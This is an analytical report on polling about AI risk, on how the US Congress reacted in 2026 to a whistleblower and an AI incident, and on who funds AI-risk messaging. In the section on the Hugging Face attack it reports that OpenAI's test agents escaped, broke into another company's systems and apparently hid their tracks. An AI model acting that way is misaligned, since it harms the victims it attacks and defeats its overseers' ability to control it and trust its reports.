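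Public opinion can appear to change when two polls offer different answers. Between 9 and 11 May, 71 per cent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, according to YouGov (2026). Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) put the share at 65 per cent. But the answers in the first poll add up to 100 per cent and those in the second to only 88, so the second probably let people say they weren't sure. Without the unsure, the share in the second poll who thought AI was moving too fast rises to 74 per cent, which is no lower than in the first.

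Small samples are another reason for caution. *AI Crosstabs* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, covers 1,007 likely voters and has a margin of error of 4.2 points. Two polls of that size could differ by almost 6 points by chance alone.

YouGov found rising worry in both Britain and the United States in September 2026. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared during a week of prominent warnings. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53 per cent of Democrats now considered the risks very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. That partisan gap fits the pattern in Pew's data. It is too early to say whether the September rise lasted.

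### Belief that AI could end humanity

People can worry about AI without thinking that it might kill everyone, so pollsters have to ask about that separately. The answers vary widely with how the question is worded.

The AI Policy Institute, which favours caution, had YouGov ask voters about the danger from AI in July 2023, and Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) published the answers. YouGov asked about technology in general, not only AI. Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strong AI rules, released a similar poll in 2026 (Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026)). The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes one that the research firm Public First ran for Politico. David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, published his own findings that autumn, and Zvi Mowshowitz quoted them in his newsletter.

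| Date and source of the poll | Americans asked | What they agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, AI Policy Institute | 1,001 voters | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | About 75% |
| March 2026, YouGov | Adults | They are at least somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| 2026, Guardrails Action | Over 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio | AI could eventually pose a risk to the survival of humanity | 60–65%, depending on the state |
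| September 2026, Politico | 2,064 adults | The risk that AI will destroy humanity is at least moderate | 63% |
| Autumn 2026, David Shor | Voters | It is at least somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival | 64% |

The polls by the AI Policy Institute and Guardrails Action used almost the same wording three years apart, and both sponsors would probably have welcomed a high number. The later figure is lower. The later poll covered only three Midwestern states, so this doesn't prove a decline, but it gives no support to the idea that campaigners have won over many people since 2023. The earlier sample wasn't politically lopsided. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 47 per cent sided with Joe Biden and 42 per cent with Trump.

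Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction over the next five centuries can honestly agree with a statement that says "could eventually". Shor's question, as he summarised it, is also hedged twice, since it is about whether AI is *likely* to be something that *could* pose a threat. His 64 per cent therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of voters expect extinction.

Politico's poll is more informative because it separated degrees of risk. Seventeen per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, which together make up the headline figure of 63 per cent. The largest of these groups chose "moderate", and some of them may not be very worried.

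Public First asked the same questions in Britain and four other countries. In each of the six countries, including the United States, between 55 and 65 per cent of people saw at least a moderate risk, according to IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). On average 12 per cent thought destruction almost certain, so Americans are gloomier than most. British and American opinion are similar on this question, even though the two countries have had rather different campaigns.

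### A poll made for persuading MPs

The YouGov poll that García Martínez shows to parliamentarians was a joint project with ControlAI. It found 79 per cent in favour of a national regulator and 87 per cent in favour of requiring proof of safety before release. Both results support ControlAI's demand for binding rules. YouGov is an established pollster, and there is no reason to think it miscounted, but a sponsor usually influences a poll by suggesting the questions and deciding which answers to publicise.

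A rule requiring proof of safety is also very easy to support, since hardly anyone would say that a company should release something without knowing whether it is safe. An MP can't tell from the percentage whether the public would still want the rule if it amounted to a ban or took away a chatbot they use at work. The MP can safely conclude that voters wouldn't punish support for a regulator, but not that they are demanding one.

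News organisations with no stake in ControlAI's campaign also ask easy questions and get equally lopsided results. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77 per cent of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, but the only alternative was to develop it quickly and accept mistakes. Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose the careful approach. Neither question had a middle option, so anyone with even a mild preference for caution counted towards the majority.

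Support is much lower for a specific measure with an obvious drawback. In Politico's American poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause development of more advanced AI, 31 per cent wanted it to continue and 22 per cent didn't know. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people wanted to stop AI altogether, because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. But they also wanted companies to slow down. Legislators may have to choose between these goals, even though respondents can sincerely want both.

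### How much it matters to voters

Voters' other priorities have been a bigger problem for campaigners than disagreement. In a poll by The Argument, an American magazine, in May and June 2026, a quarter of voters thought humanity could go extinct but didn't rank AI as an important issue. Only 6 per cent put it among their top two issues.

Shor's firm regularly ranks 39 issues by their importance to voters. At the start of 2026 AI was 29th, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year (Blue Rose Research (2026)). By spring it was ahead of guns, climate change and abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. In a single week that autumn, its importance rose as much as it had in the whole preceding year, but it still ranked only 22nd, roughly level with crime.

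A jump this large in one week is the best evidence that something in the news changed voters' minds. The change would have been easy to miss in the polls on extinction, because someone who has vaguely believed in a danger for years can start to take it seriously without changing their answer. But the importance voters give AI can fall as quickly as it rises once the news turns to other topics. It had also been rising for at least a year before the jump, so the incidents sped up an existing trend.

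80,000 Hours accepts that large majorities think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't yet consider the issue extremely important. It thinks the US government won't do what is needed unless AI risk becomes one of the country's top two or three priorities, far above its ranking of 22nd.

### Votes against data centres

By the midterm elections of November 2026, AI seemed to have become a leading issue. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than half of voters told NBC that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise found that data centres were a major factor for over half.

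Voters can name as many major factors as they like, though. About nine in ten told CBS that government corruption was one, and about as many named the cost of living. When CBS asked for the single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). Wiblin, who wants the government to slow AI down, guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the backlash against the Republicans, but he doesn't explain how he ranked it.

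It would also be wrong to assume that these voters fear extinction, because NBC's figure combines AI with data centres and so includes people worried about noise from a building near their home. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, published by Talking Points Memo, reports that voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to limit data centres or related construction, including a ban in Ohio. In an August survey of 1,000 Americans by the researchers who wrote the article, 65 per cent opposed having a data centre in their community.

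They also asked people to explain their opposition in their own words:

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment, including water supplies | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise and ugly buildings | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Only the distrustful 13 per cent come close to the campaigners' argument, and some of them may simply dislike technology companies. But one person in this group wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to ControlAI's own message.

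A local ban on data centres is also a poor remedy for fears of superintelligence, because a developer can build in another state and train the same model there. Some campaigners may still welcome the bans, since a shortage of data centres would slow the whole industry. But a politician who won by opposing a data centre has promised voters nothing about loss of control, and could keep opposing data centres while voting against every AI safety bill.

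The two kinds of opposition overlap. CBS found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* calls them "two distinct channels of opposition directed at the same thing", which seems about right. A campaigner can build a coalition from both groups, but shouldn't assume that everyone in it has been persuaded about AI risk.

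### Jobs, bills and chatbots

Most people who worry about AI do so for reasons unrelated to videos about extinction. In a 2025 survey, Pew Research Center asked the 57 per cent of Americans who thought AI posed high risks to society for their main reason. *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) reports that 27 per cent of this group feared the loss of human abilities and connections, 18 per cent worried about threats to accurate information and 17 per cent doubted that people could control AI. That last group is about one in ten Americans, and some of them were worried that governments would be slow to pass laws rather than that machines would escape human control.

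Fear of job losses is the strongest rival explanation because it has risen in the same groups as general concern. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 58 to 75 per cent, while the share of Republicans slipped from 70 to 68 per cent. Among adults under 30, whose general concern also kept rising, the share went from 61 to 73 per cent. CBS found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. The cause could also run the other way, since people who have come to dislike AI may expect the worst of it.

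When the Associated Press interviewed a truck driver about the AP-NORC poll, his greatest worry was self-driving trucks, but he also brought up the 1984 film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody" (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). Campaigners can't take credit for the idea that AI could cause human extinction, which their audience has known for forty years, although they may have persuaded some people to take it more seriously.

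Concern about AI's use of electricity and water probably explains some of the rise among Democrats. In September 2026, about two-thirds of them were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with about half of them a year earlier, according to an AP poll described in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). About 60 per cent of voters wanted limits on new data centres.

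The effect of deepfakes on public opinion is harder to assess. In YouGov's March survey, 84 per cent of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, twice as many as were concerned about it ending the human race. Fake videos are therefore a plausible reason for people's dislike of AI, but a single survey can't show that they caused a change in opinion.

Using chatbots doesn't seem to have made Americans more worried overall. The share who use them rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in early 2026, while general concern stayed almost level. Thirty per cent of people said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5 per cent said they hurt it. Regular use may still make the campaigners' case easier to believe, because someone who has seen a chatbot write a working program is less likely to think it can do only simple tasks.

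### Did the videos come first?

If explainer media had changed many people's minds, we might expect concern to rise after the biggest releases. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the documentary *The AI Doc* and most of the first Frame fellows' work came out between Pew's 2025 and 2026 surveys. General concern rose by two points, which could easily be chance.

But a national poll would probably miss the effect of even a very successful video. The *AI 2027* video had 8.9 million views by December 2025, and the United States has roughly 270 million adults. Even if every view had come from a different American adult who then went from unconcerned to concerned, the national figure would have risen by only about 3 points. The real effect would be smaller, because many viewers live abroad, watched more than once or were worried already. The flat polls count against any claim that videos changed opinion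 across the whole country, but they don't contradict the experiments in which people became more worried after hearing the case.

Communicators can more plausibly take credit for some of AI's slow rise in importance to the public during 2025, when the *AI 2027* video and the book both came out. But people were also reading about lay-offs and data centres that year, and AI's place in a ranking doesn't show which of these caused the rise.

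The sudden rise in the autumn of 2026 fits the news much better than it fits the release of any video or book. Mowshowitz, who shares the campaigners' alarm and would have reason to credit them, attributes the public's shift to the attack on Hugging Face and calls Coxon's resignation the tipping point. The attack alone had not been enough, since most people in Engagious' summer focus groups had never heard of it. Millions of people learned what had happened, and why it might matter, only after somebody explained it.

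Coxon was trying to warn the public, so in a broad sense a communicator did help cause the jump. But people listened to him because he had worked at Anthropic and given up his job, and fellowships and advertising can't easily reproduce that. Earlier books and videos may have helped journalists and viewers make sense of his warning. To test this, a pollster would have had to ask the same people before and after the resignation what they had watched and read.

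Some explainers also followed the news instead of preparing people for it. The items 80,000 Hours now suggests sending to friends include its own podcast episode on the Hugging Face attack. People who are already frightened look for such material, so a video's audience can grow because opinion has moved, and its maker may wrongly conclude that the video moved opinion.

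## What moved the US Congress in the autumn of 2026?

In September 2026, dozens of members of Congress called for action on AI within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. His warning carried more weight because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company that summer, and the heads of three AI companies soon backed calls to slow down. Earlier campaigning seems to have affected what members proposed more than how many spoke up. By early December, none of the main bills had become law.

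### Before the summer

Few members of Congress had taken much interest in the risk of losing control of AI. By May, ControlAI had met 18 of the 535 members, along with staff in more than 90 offices. Senator Bernie Sanders was unusual in making videos with researchers who warn about the risk.

Even members who took the warning seriously didn't necessarily want a law. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Later, as co-chair of the House AI Task Force, he told Politico that fear of the most advanced models alone didn't justify legislation, and that someone would first have to show him the specific danger a law would prevent. Politico's article, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, also quotes Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the task force, who thought requiring licences for such models would be "the wrong path".

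By the spring of 2026, some members of both parties were uneasy about AI. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes an April meeting of a House subcommittee with AI executives, academics and a lobbyist who used to work at the Pentagon. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, did not trust Congress to set sensible limits in time. Others asked about pornographic fakes, chatbots in government offices and how a district could attract AI firms. Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos model could get past ordinary computer security worried many members, so company news was already influencing what they said.

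A law looked unlikely to pass soon. In June, Sam Altman toured the Capitol to promote OpenAI's plan for federal oversight and met Sanders and the leaders of both parties. When Semafor asked Senator Maria Cantwell whether Congress could pass anything that year, she replied, "It's June" (*AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*). Many Democrats preferred to wait until after the November elections, when they might have more control over any legislation. But Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were about to publish draft national rules.

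### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. The agents also appeared to conspire to hide their tracks, according to Sanger and Volz in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*.

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Two days later, Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile account of the campaigners, quotes Lieu's press release, which cited the attack and declared that the danger was "no longer theoretical". This is unusually clear evidence that an event changed a legislator's behaviour, because Lieu had already said what he was missing, the attack supplied it, and he gave it as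 his reason. But two days is very little time to write a bill, so someone had probably started on the text earlier.

Obernolte introduced his and Trahan's bill, the FRONTIER Act, on the same day. They had been working on it since at least June, so the attack can't have given them the idea, though it may have affected the timing.

On 28 July, about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to help slow the automation of AI research. But in mid-September, Sanger and Volz wrote that there had still been almost no substantive response in Washington.

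### Coxon's thread

On 8 September, Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He was 27 and had worked at Anthropic for about four months, after working at OpenAI. He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving before they vested, but kept some in OpenAI.

By 25 September the post had more than 170 million views, according to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026). Many may have been very brief or from abroad, but even the *AI 2027* video had only about a twentieth as many views after several months.

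Coxon was fairly junior, but some of his former colleagues backed him up. The Indian Express reported that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Another researcher there, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction could come in the next few years. Both still worked at Anthropic, so a legislator couldn't attribute the warning to one unhappy employee.

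The table shows what happened over the next week. It draws on Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026), *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (Hindustan Times), *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (eNCA, 2026) and *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails* (Formosa Deportiva). The last three are reprints of American or agency reports.

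| September | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 | Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, says on television, "This is scary stuff." Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asks for a special session of Congress. Sanders invites colleagues to a private briefing on AI risks the following week. |
| 9 | Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal write to Altman about the attack on Hugging Face. Hawley tells him that a subcommittee is investigating it. |
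| 10 | President Trump says he has no concerns about AI leading to human extinction. |
| 11 | A group of Democrats led by Sam Liccardo asks the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to keep the House in session until it advances AI safeguards. |
| 12 | Dario Amodei calls on AI companies to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk agree. |
| 13 | Johnson says an emergency session would lose the race with China. |
| 14 | Trump writes that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president. Chuck Schumer asks for a classified briefing for all senators. |

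Several politicians said they were alarmed because the warnings came from inside the industry. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, said, "Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping." Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, opened a hearing on surveillance by citing researchers and "even CEOs" who believed AI could lead to human extinction. She then announced a bill that would require AI companies to have a national charter, as banks do (News India Times' *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI*). She was already campaigning against technology monopolies, and the warnings gave her another argument.

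The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, made a more basic objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She said scientific claims must be open to disproof, and she didn't think these were. A senator can ask researchers whether they believe what Coxon says they believe, but their answers won't show whether they are right.

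Other critics doubted that Coxon had acted alone. Around the time he called AI scary, Cruz shared posts in which people asked whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, later obtained a 9 September email in which a public relations firm tried to book an interview for Coxon. The firm represents Eliezer Yudkowsky and works with MIRI. Coxon had told Fox News that he had not worked with any third parties "at all". He told the Washington Post that about ten people in a group chat had helped spread his post, but only after he published it.

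The email was sent after the thread, so it doesn't show that the firm had anything to do with his decision to resign. Pirate Wires also claims that the firm had booked interviews with Nate Soares in advance to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If so, campaigners helped to plan the publicity and deserve more of the credit or blame for the attention the announcement received. RedState, a partisan outlet, treats the denials as false, but Coxon may have thought the question was about his decision to speak out.

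### What members proposed

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The table covers four of the most prominent proposals on advanced AI and shows when each became public, because an event can't have inspired a bill that was already under way. Some of the details come from Semafor, eNCA, The Indian Express and ethanelasky (2026, *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*).

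| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Earliest public sign | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Trahan and Obernolte | Set national rules for advanced models | June, before the attack | Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Lieu and Moran | Make developers keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down powerful systems | 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure | Pending |
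| Senate bill on catastrophic risks | John Thune and Amy Klobuchar | Make developers test models with government experts | July | Still a draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Sanders and Greg Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a regulator has set rules | 8 September, the day of Coxon's post | Pending |

Coxon's thread did not inspire any of the four. Perrigo reported on the planned ban the day Coxon posted, so Sanders and Casar must have started work on it earlier. But they had a much larger audience when they announced the full proposal on 23 September.

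Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence defines it as an AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains", or one with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", for example by overthrowing the federal government (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). Meeting either test is enough, so a system could be illegal without being able to overthrow a government. ControlAI's British draft would ban only systems that can defeat or get around the state, though it also restricts the steps towards them. The American bill would also target AI that improves itself without human help, and prohibit using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. A new cabinet-level department would oversee the industry, because Casar doesn't trust auditors who are paid by the companies (MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*).

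His opponents mostly answered that China would overtake the United States. Casar replied that developers in China train their models on American ones, so an American pause would slow both countries and show China that the United States was serious about a treaty. That might work, but only as long as Chinese developers depend on American models. Trump rejected the whole idea. In the same week, he told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence" and ordered his administration to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", apparently unaware that researchers use the word for something else.

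The Senate bill seemed more likely to pass, since Thune, the Senate Republican leader, supported it, as did Cruz. Hindustan Times describes it as a response to nuclear and biological threats that AI might make possible. Such a law would be useful, but it addresses a different danger from the one Coxon had described, so a senator frightened by his thread could back a bill that did little about the danger he warned of. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks in the Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the result would let the industry regulate itself (Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*).

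They also had little time. The House had only four working days left before the elections, and Johnson planned to use those days for a narrow bill on data centres. On 29 September he stood beside Trump and several technology executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026)).

California went further than Congress. On 9 September, the governor signed what The Indian Express calls the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. The legislature must have done nearly all of its work before Coxon's post on 8 September, so the post probably had little to do with the law.

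### A new majority and the same president

The elections on 3 November changed the prospects for AI legislation more than any warning had. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Campaigners can't take much credit for this, because more voters were concerned about the cost of living and corruption than about AI.

Supporters of a bill still need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic side. Wiblin thinks this is probably achievable. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 67 senators and 290 members of the House, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Wiblin doubts that a strong law could get that many votes.

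He names Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republican senators who have led the push to act. But ethanelasky calls Blackburn's bill "anti-AI safety" because it would override state laws. Members who agree that Congress must act on AI can still want opposite policies.

Congress could work around a veto by attaching AI provisions to the annual defence bill, which is hard for a president to reject, or by holding hearings and questioning company staff under oath. Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and kill switches might win large majorities in both parties. He doesn't think any of this would be enough to prevent a disaster.

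More ambitious rules may also lose Republican support. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would override only weaker state laws. It would also require audits of research in which AI helps to build its successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. In September she told an audience of campaigners that Congress needed "a long sequence of small correct decisions" (The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*). Her rewritten bill is more than a small step, presumably because she no longer needs Republican votes to pass it in the House.

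Democrats have also argued about which committee should handle AI. Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Lieu privately suggested one to Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January. AI touches on defence, energy, employment and consumer law, which belong to separate committees that rarely act together. A single committee would solve that problem, but it would take power from the existing ones, and by November some of their incoming leaders were lobbying against it.

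The Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong still liked the idea of a select committee, because staff on other committees would no longer have to spend time learning about AI. If others think the same way, a select committee could give campaigners fewer members to brief but leave most of Congress knowing less about AI.

On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader. His challenger, Chris Van Hollen, had supported a joint committee of both chambers, as did the Center for American Progress in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. Schumer had not said whether he supported one. By then, more than two dozen House members had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions. Moran, one of its leaders, had responded to Coxon's thread by calling for prudence and saying that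 "we need AI to flourish". He had also co-sponsored the kill switch bill in July, so members could support the bill without sharing Coxon's fears.

Amodei also proposed legislation to slow the development of advanced AI. AI safety experts warned that his proposal would still allow dangerous progress, and Casar and Sanders kept pressing for their ban (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). In June, Altman had struggled to interest Congress in a much milder plan.

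### Events, insiders or groundwork?

The attack on Hugging Face might eventually have alarmed Congress even without Coxon's thread, and Lieu's bill is good evidence that the attack mattered. But Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Altman about the attack on 9 September, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed it and one day after Coxon's thread. The August recess is a weak explanation for the delay, because members were still in recess when they responded to Coxon. Some may have been waiting for the independent investigation that METR and Redwood Research published on 26 August, but that would not explain why Congress stayed relatively quiet for two more weeks and then produced letters and proposals in a single day.

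Another explanation is that members trust people from inside the companies, which fits the timing and what many of them said. Cruz and Luna reacted three days before Amodei's essay, so the company heads can't have prompted the first responses, though they may have strengthened the later ones. But the more than a thousand employees who signed the July letter were insiders too. Coxon had the advantage of a simple story about one person who gave up a job and shares, while they had signed a policy letter and kept their jobs. He also spoke when more people knew about the attack. An insider or an incident alone would probably have had much less effect.

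The case that years of briefings and explainer media moved Congress depends heavily on Casar. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* directly convinced Casar of the danger and prepared him and others to react to the attack and the resignation. Mowshowitz is not a neutral witness, but the content of Casar's proposal supports his account. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Casar wants a ban and an international agreement, and he says nobody can win the race. He told NPR that superintelligence could "defy commands to be turned off" (WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026)).

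Casar had other reasons to oppose the AI companies. Two days before Coxon's thread, he was urging progressives to fight "AI oligarchs" and job losses, according to Common Dreams' *'We Don't Have to Let It Happen'* (2026). He might well have wanted to regulate the companies even if he hadn't read the book. The book probably does more to explain why he asked for a ban on superintelligence instead of, say, a tax on automation.

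Soares's experience is evidence both for and against the campaigners' influence. He told New York magazine's Intelligencer that he used to fight for lawmakers' attention. When he met one representative in Washington that autumn, about six members came through the room, asking things like "How much time do we have?" and "What do we do?" Years of work had made Soares someone they wanted to consult. But he thought they were asking these questions for the first time, so earlier briefings and videos had evidently not answered them.

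In the Hindustan Times article, Sam Silverman, an adviser on technology and politics, went further and said that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. He gave no count, and some senators had met researchers at Schumer's forums in 2023. Still, he may be roughly right about Congress as a whole. ControlAI's 18 members are only about one in thirty members of Congress, and briefed staffers don't always pass on what they heard.

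Some senators knew the subject well by the time Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI. An observer quoted by Mowshowitz was surprised that most of them understood terms such as "misalignment", which means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They worked out for themselves why letting such systems build their successors would be risky, and one asked whether Congress should make that illegal. The observer was delighted by the hearing, so this is not a neutral assessment. The senators had also had weeks to prepare, and those who attend a hearing on rogue AI are not typical of Congress.

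The witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the head of Apollo Research, whose work García Martínez uses in her briefings. When senators suddenly wanted an explanation, they could call on people who had spent years preparing one. This may be the main contribution of the earlier work, even if no one in Congress had read or watched it beforehand.

At the April meeting, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, talked about electricity, the climate and military uses of AI. By November she was saying that Congress's top priority must be to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and that this couldn't wait until 2027 (Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). She was responding to a warning from Meta's chief AI officer, and asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to speak out. That suggests insiders had influenced her, although she may already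 have had other worries in April that she didn't mention.

Wiblin credits the attack and Coxon's resignation above all for the support in Congress, although his employer has spent heavily on explainer videos and he had reason to give them more credit. ControlAI knows which offices it had briefed by May, and members' statements from September are public. A researcher could test his view by checking whether the members ControlAI had briefed responded to Coxon faster, or were more likely to propose something specific, than colleagues with the same party and committees. A difference would not prove that the briefings worked, because the offices that agreed to one were probably already more interested in AI. Finding no difference would make it hard to argue that the briefings had prepared Congress for September.

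## Who pays for the message, and what harm could it do?

Much of the money for warning people about AI comes from a few technology fortunes, and two of the best-known donors were early investors in Anthropic. Critics say the money buys an appearance of independent agreement, and that the warnings help the companies they warn about. Others worry that talk of everyone dying drives people to despair or violence. Some AI companies could gain from new rules, but there is little sign that the warnings began as marketing.

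### A few large donors

Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through their foundation, Good Ventures, with advice from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, is another major donor.

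Funders began paying for popular content more recently. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* lists documentaries, YouTube videos, podcasts and books among the work it may support. Through its *Digital Media Accelerator*, the Future of Life Institute seeks creators who already have a following and would discuss AI safety regularly. The Center for AI Safety also gives grants to creators.

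| Funder | What it pays for | Its own stake |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Fellows in government, research, media about AI risk | Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic |
| Future of Life Institute | 30 creator projects by April 2026, with a planned budget of $100,000 a month | It campaigns for limits on AI |
| ControlAI | Sponsored videos | It wants a ban on superintelligence |
| MIRI | Part of the Plz Don't Kill Us programme | Its founder and president wrote a book calling for a halt |
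| Anthropic | $40 million for Public First's political work | It sells AI and could gain from rules that burden rivals |
| Donors to Leading the Future | Build American AI's advertisements and influencers | Several run or invest in AI companies |

In a partisan essay about AI regulation, Glasspool Malone and Malone argue that the same donors fund every stage of the process: the researchers who define the threat, the fellowships that train experts, the groups that propose rules and the journalism programmes that explain the danger to the public. They don't allege a conspiracy. In their view, people can sincerely share a belief while working for institutions that donors built around it, and once those institutions cite one another, outsiders see what looks like an independent scientific consensus.

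A politician who hears the same warning from a think tank, a fellow and a YouTuber may count them as three independent sources, even though one donor helped to pay for all of them. Journalism isn't entirely separate either. Transformer notes that its publisher runs the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists and pays for them to work in major newsrooms.

The Malones also criticise METR, which helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new commitments without saying who had given most of the money. It also receives free access to models from the companies it evaluates. METR may need that access to do its job, but it could easily publish a list of donors and amounts.

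Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. He notes that most of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey were academics, although few of those invited took part, so they may not be typical. Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is a participant in the dispute. Still, donors can't have created the concern of people like Hinton and Bengio, who were famous long before they began to warn about extinction. Donations better explain why people who share that concern have so many organisations to publicise it.

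### Fellows in congressional offices

In October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute, which placed fellows in government, received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, and Good Ventures gave it another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

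Critics feared that the fellows would push Congress to focus on distant catastrophes instead of other problems, which would benefit AI companies with ties to the same donors. The worry is more serious because congressional offices have so few people who understand AI that a fellow may be the only one in the office who can judge a draft bill. Voters also don't know who pays that fellow's salary.

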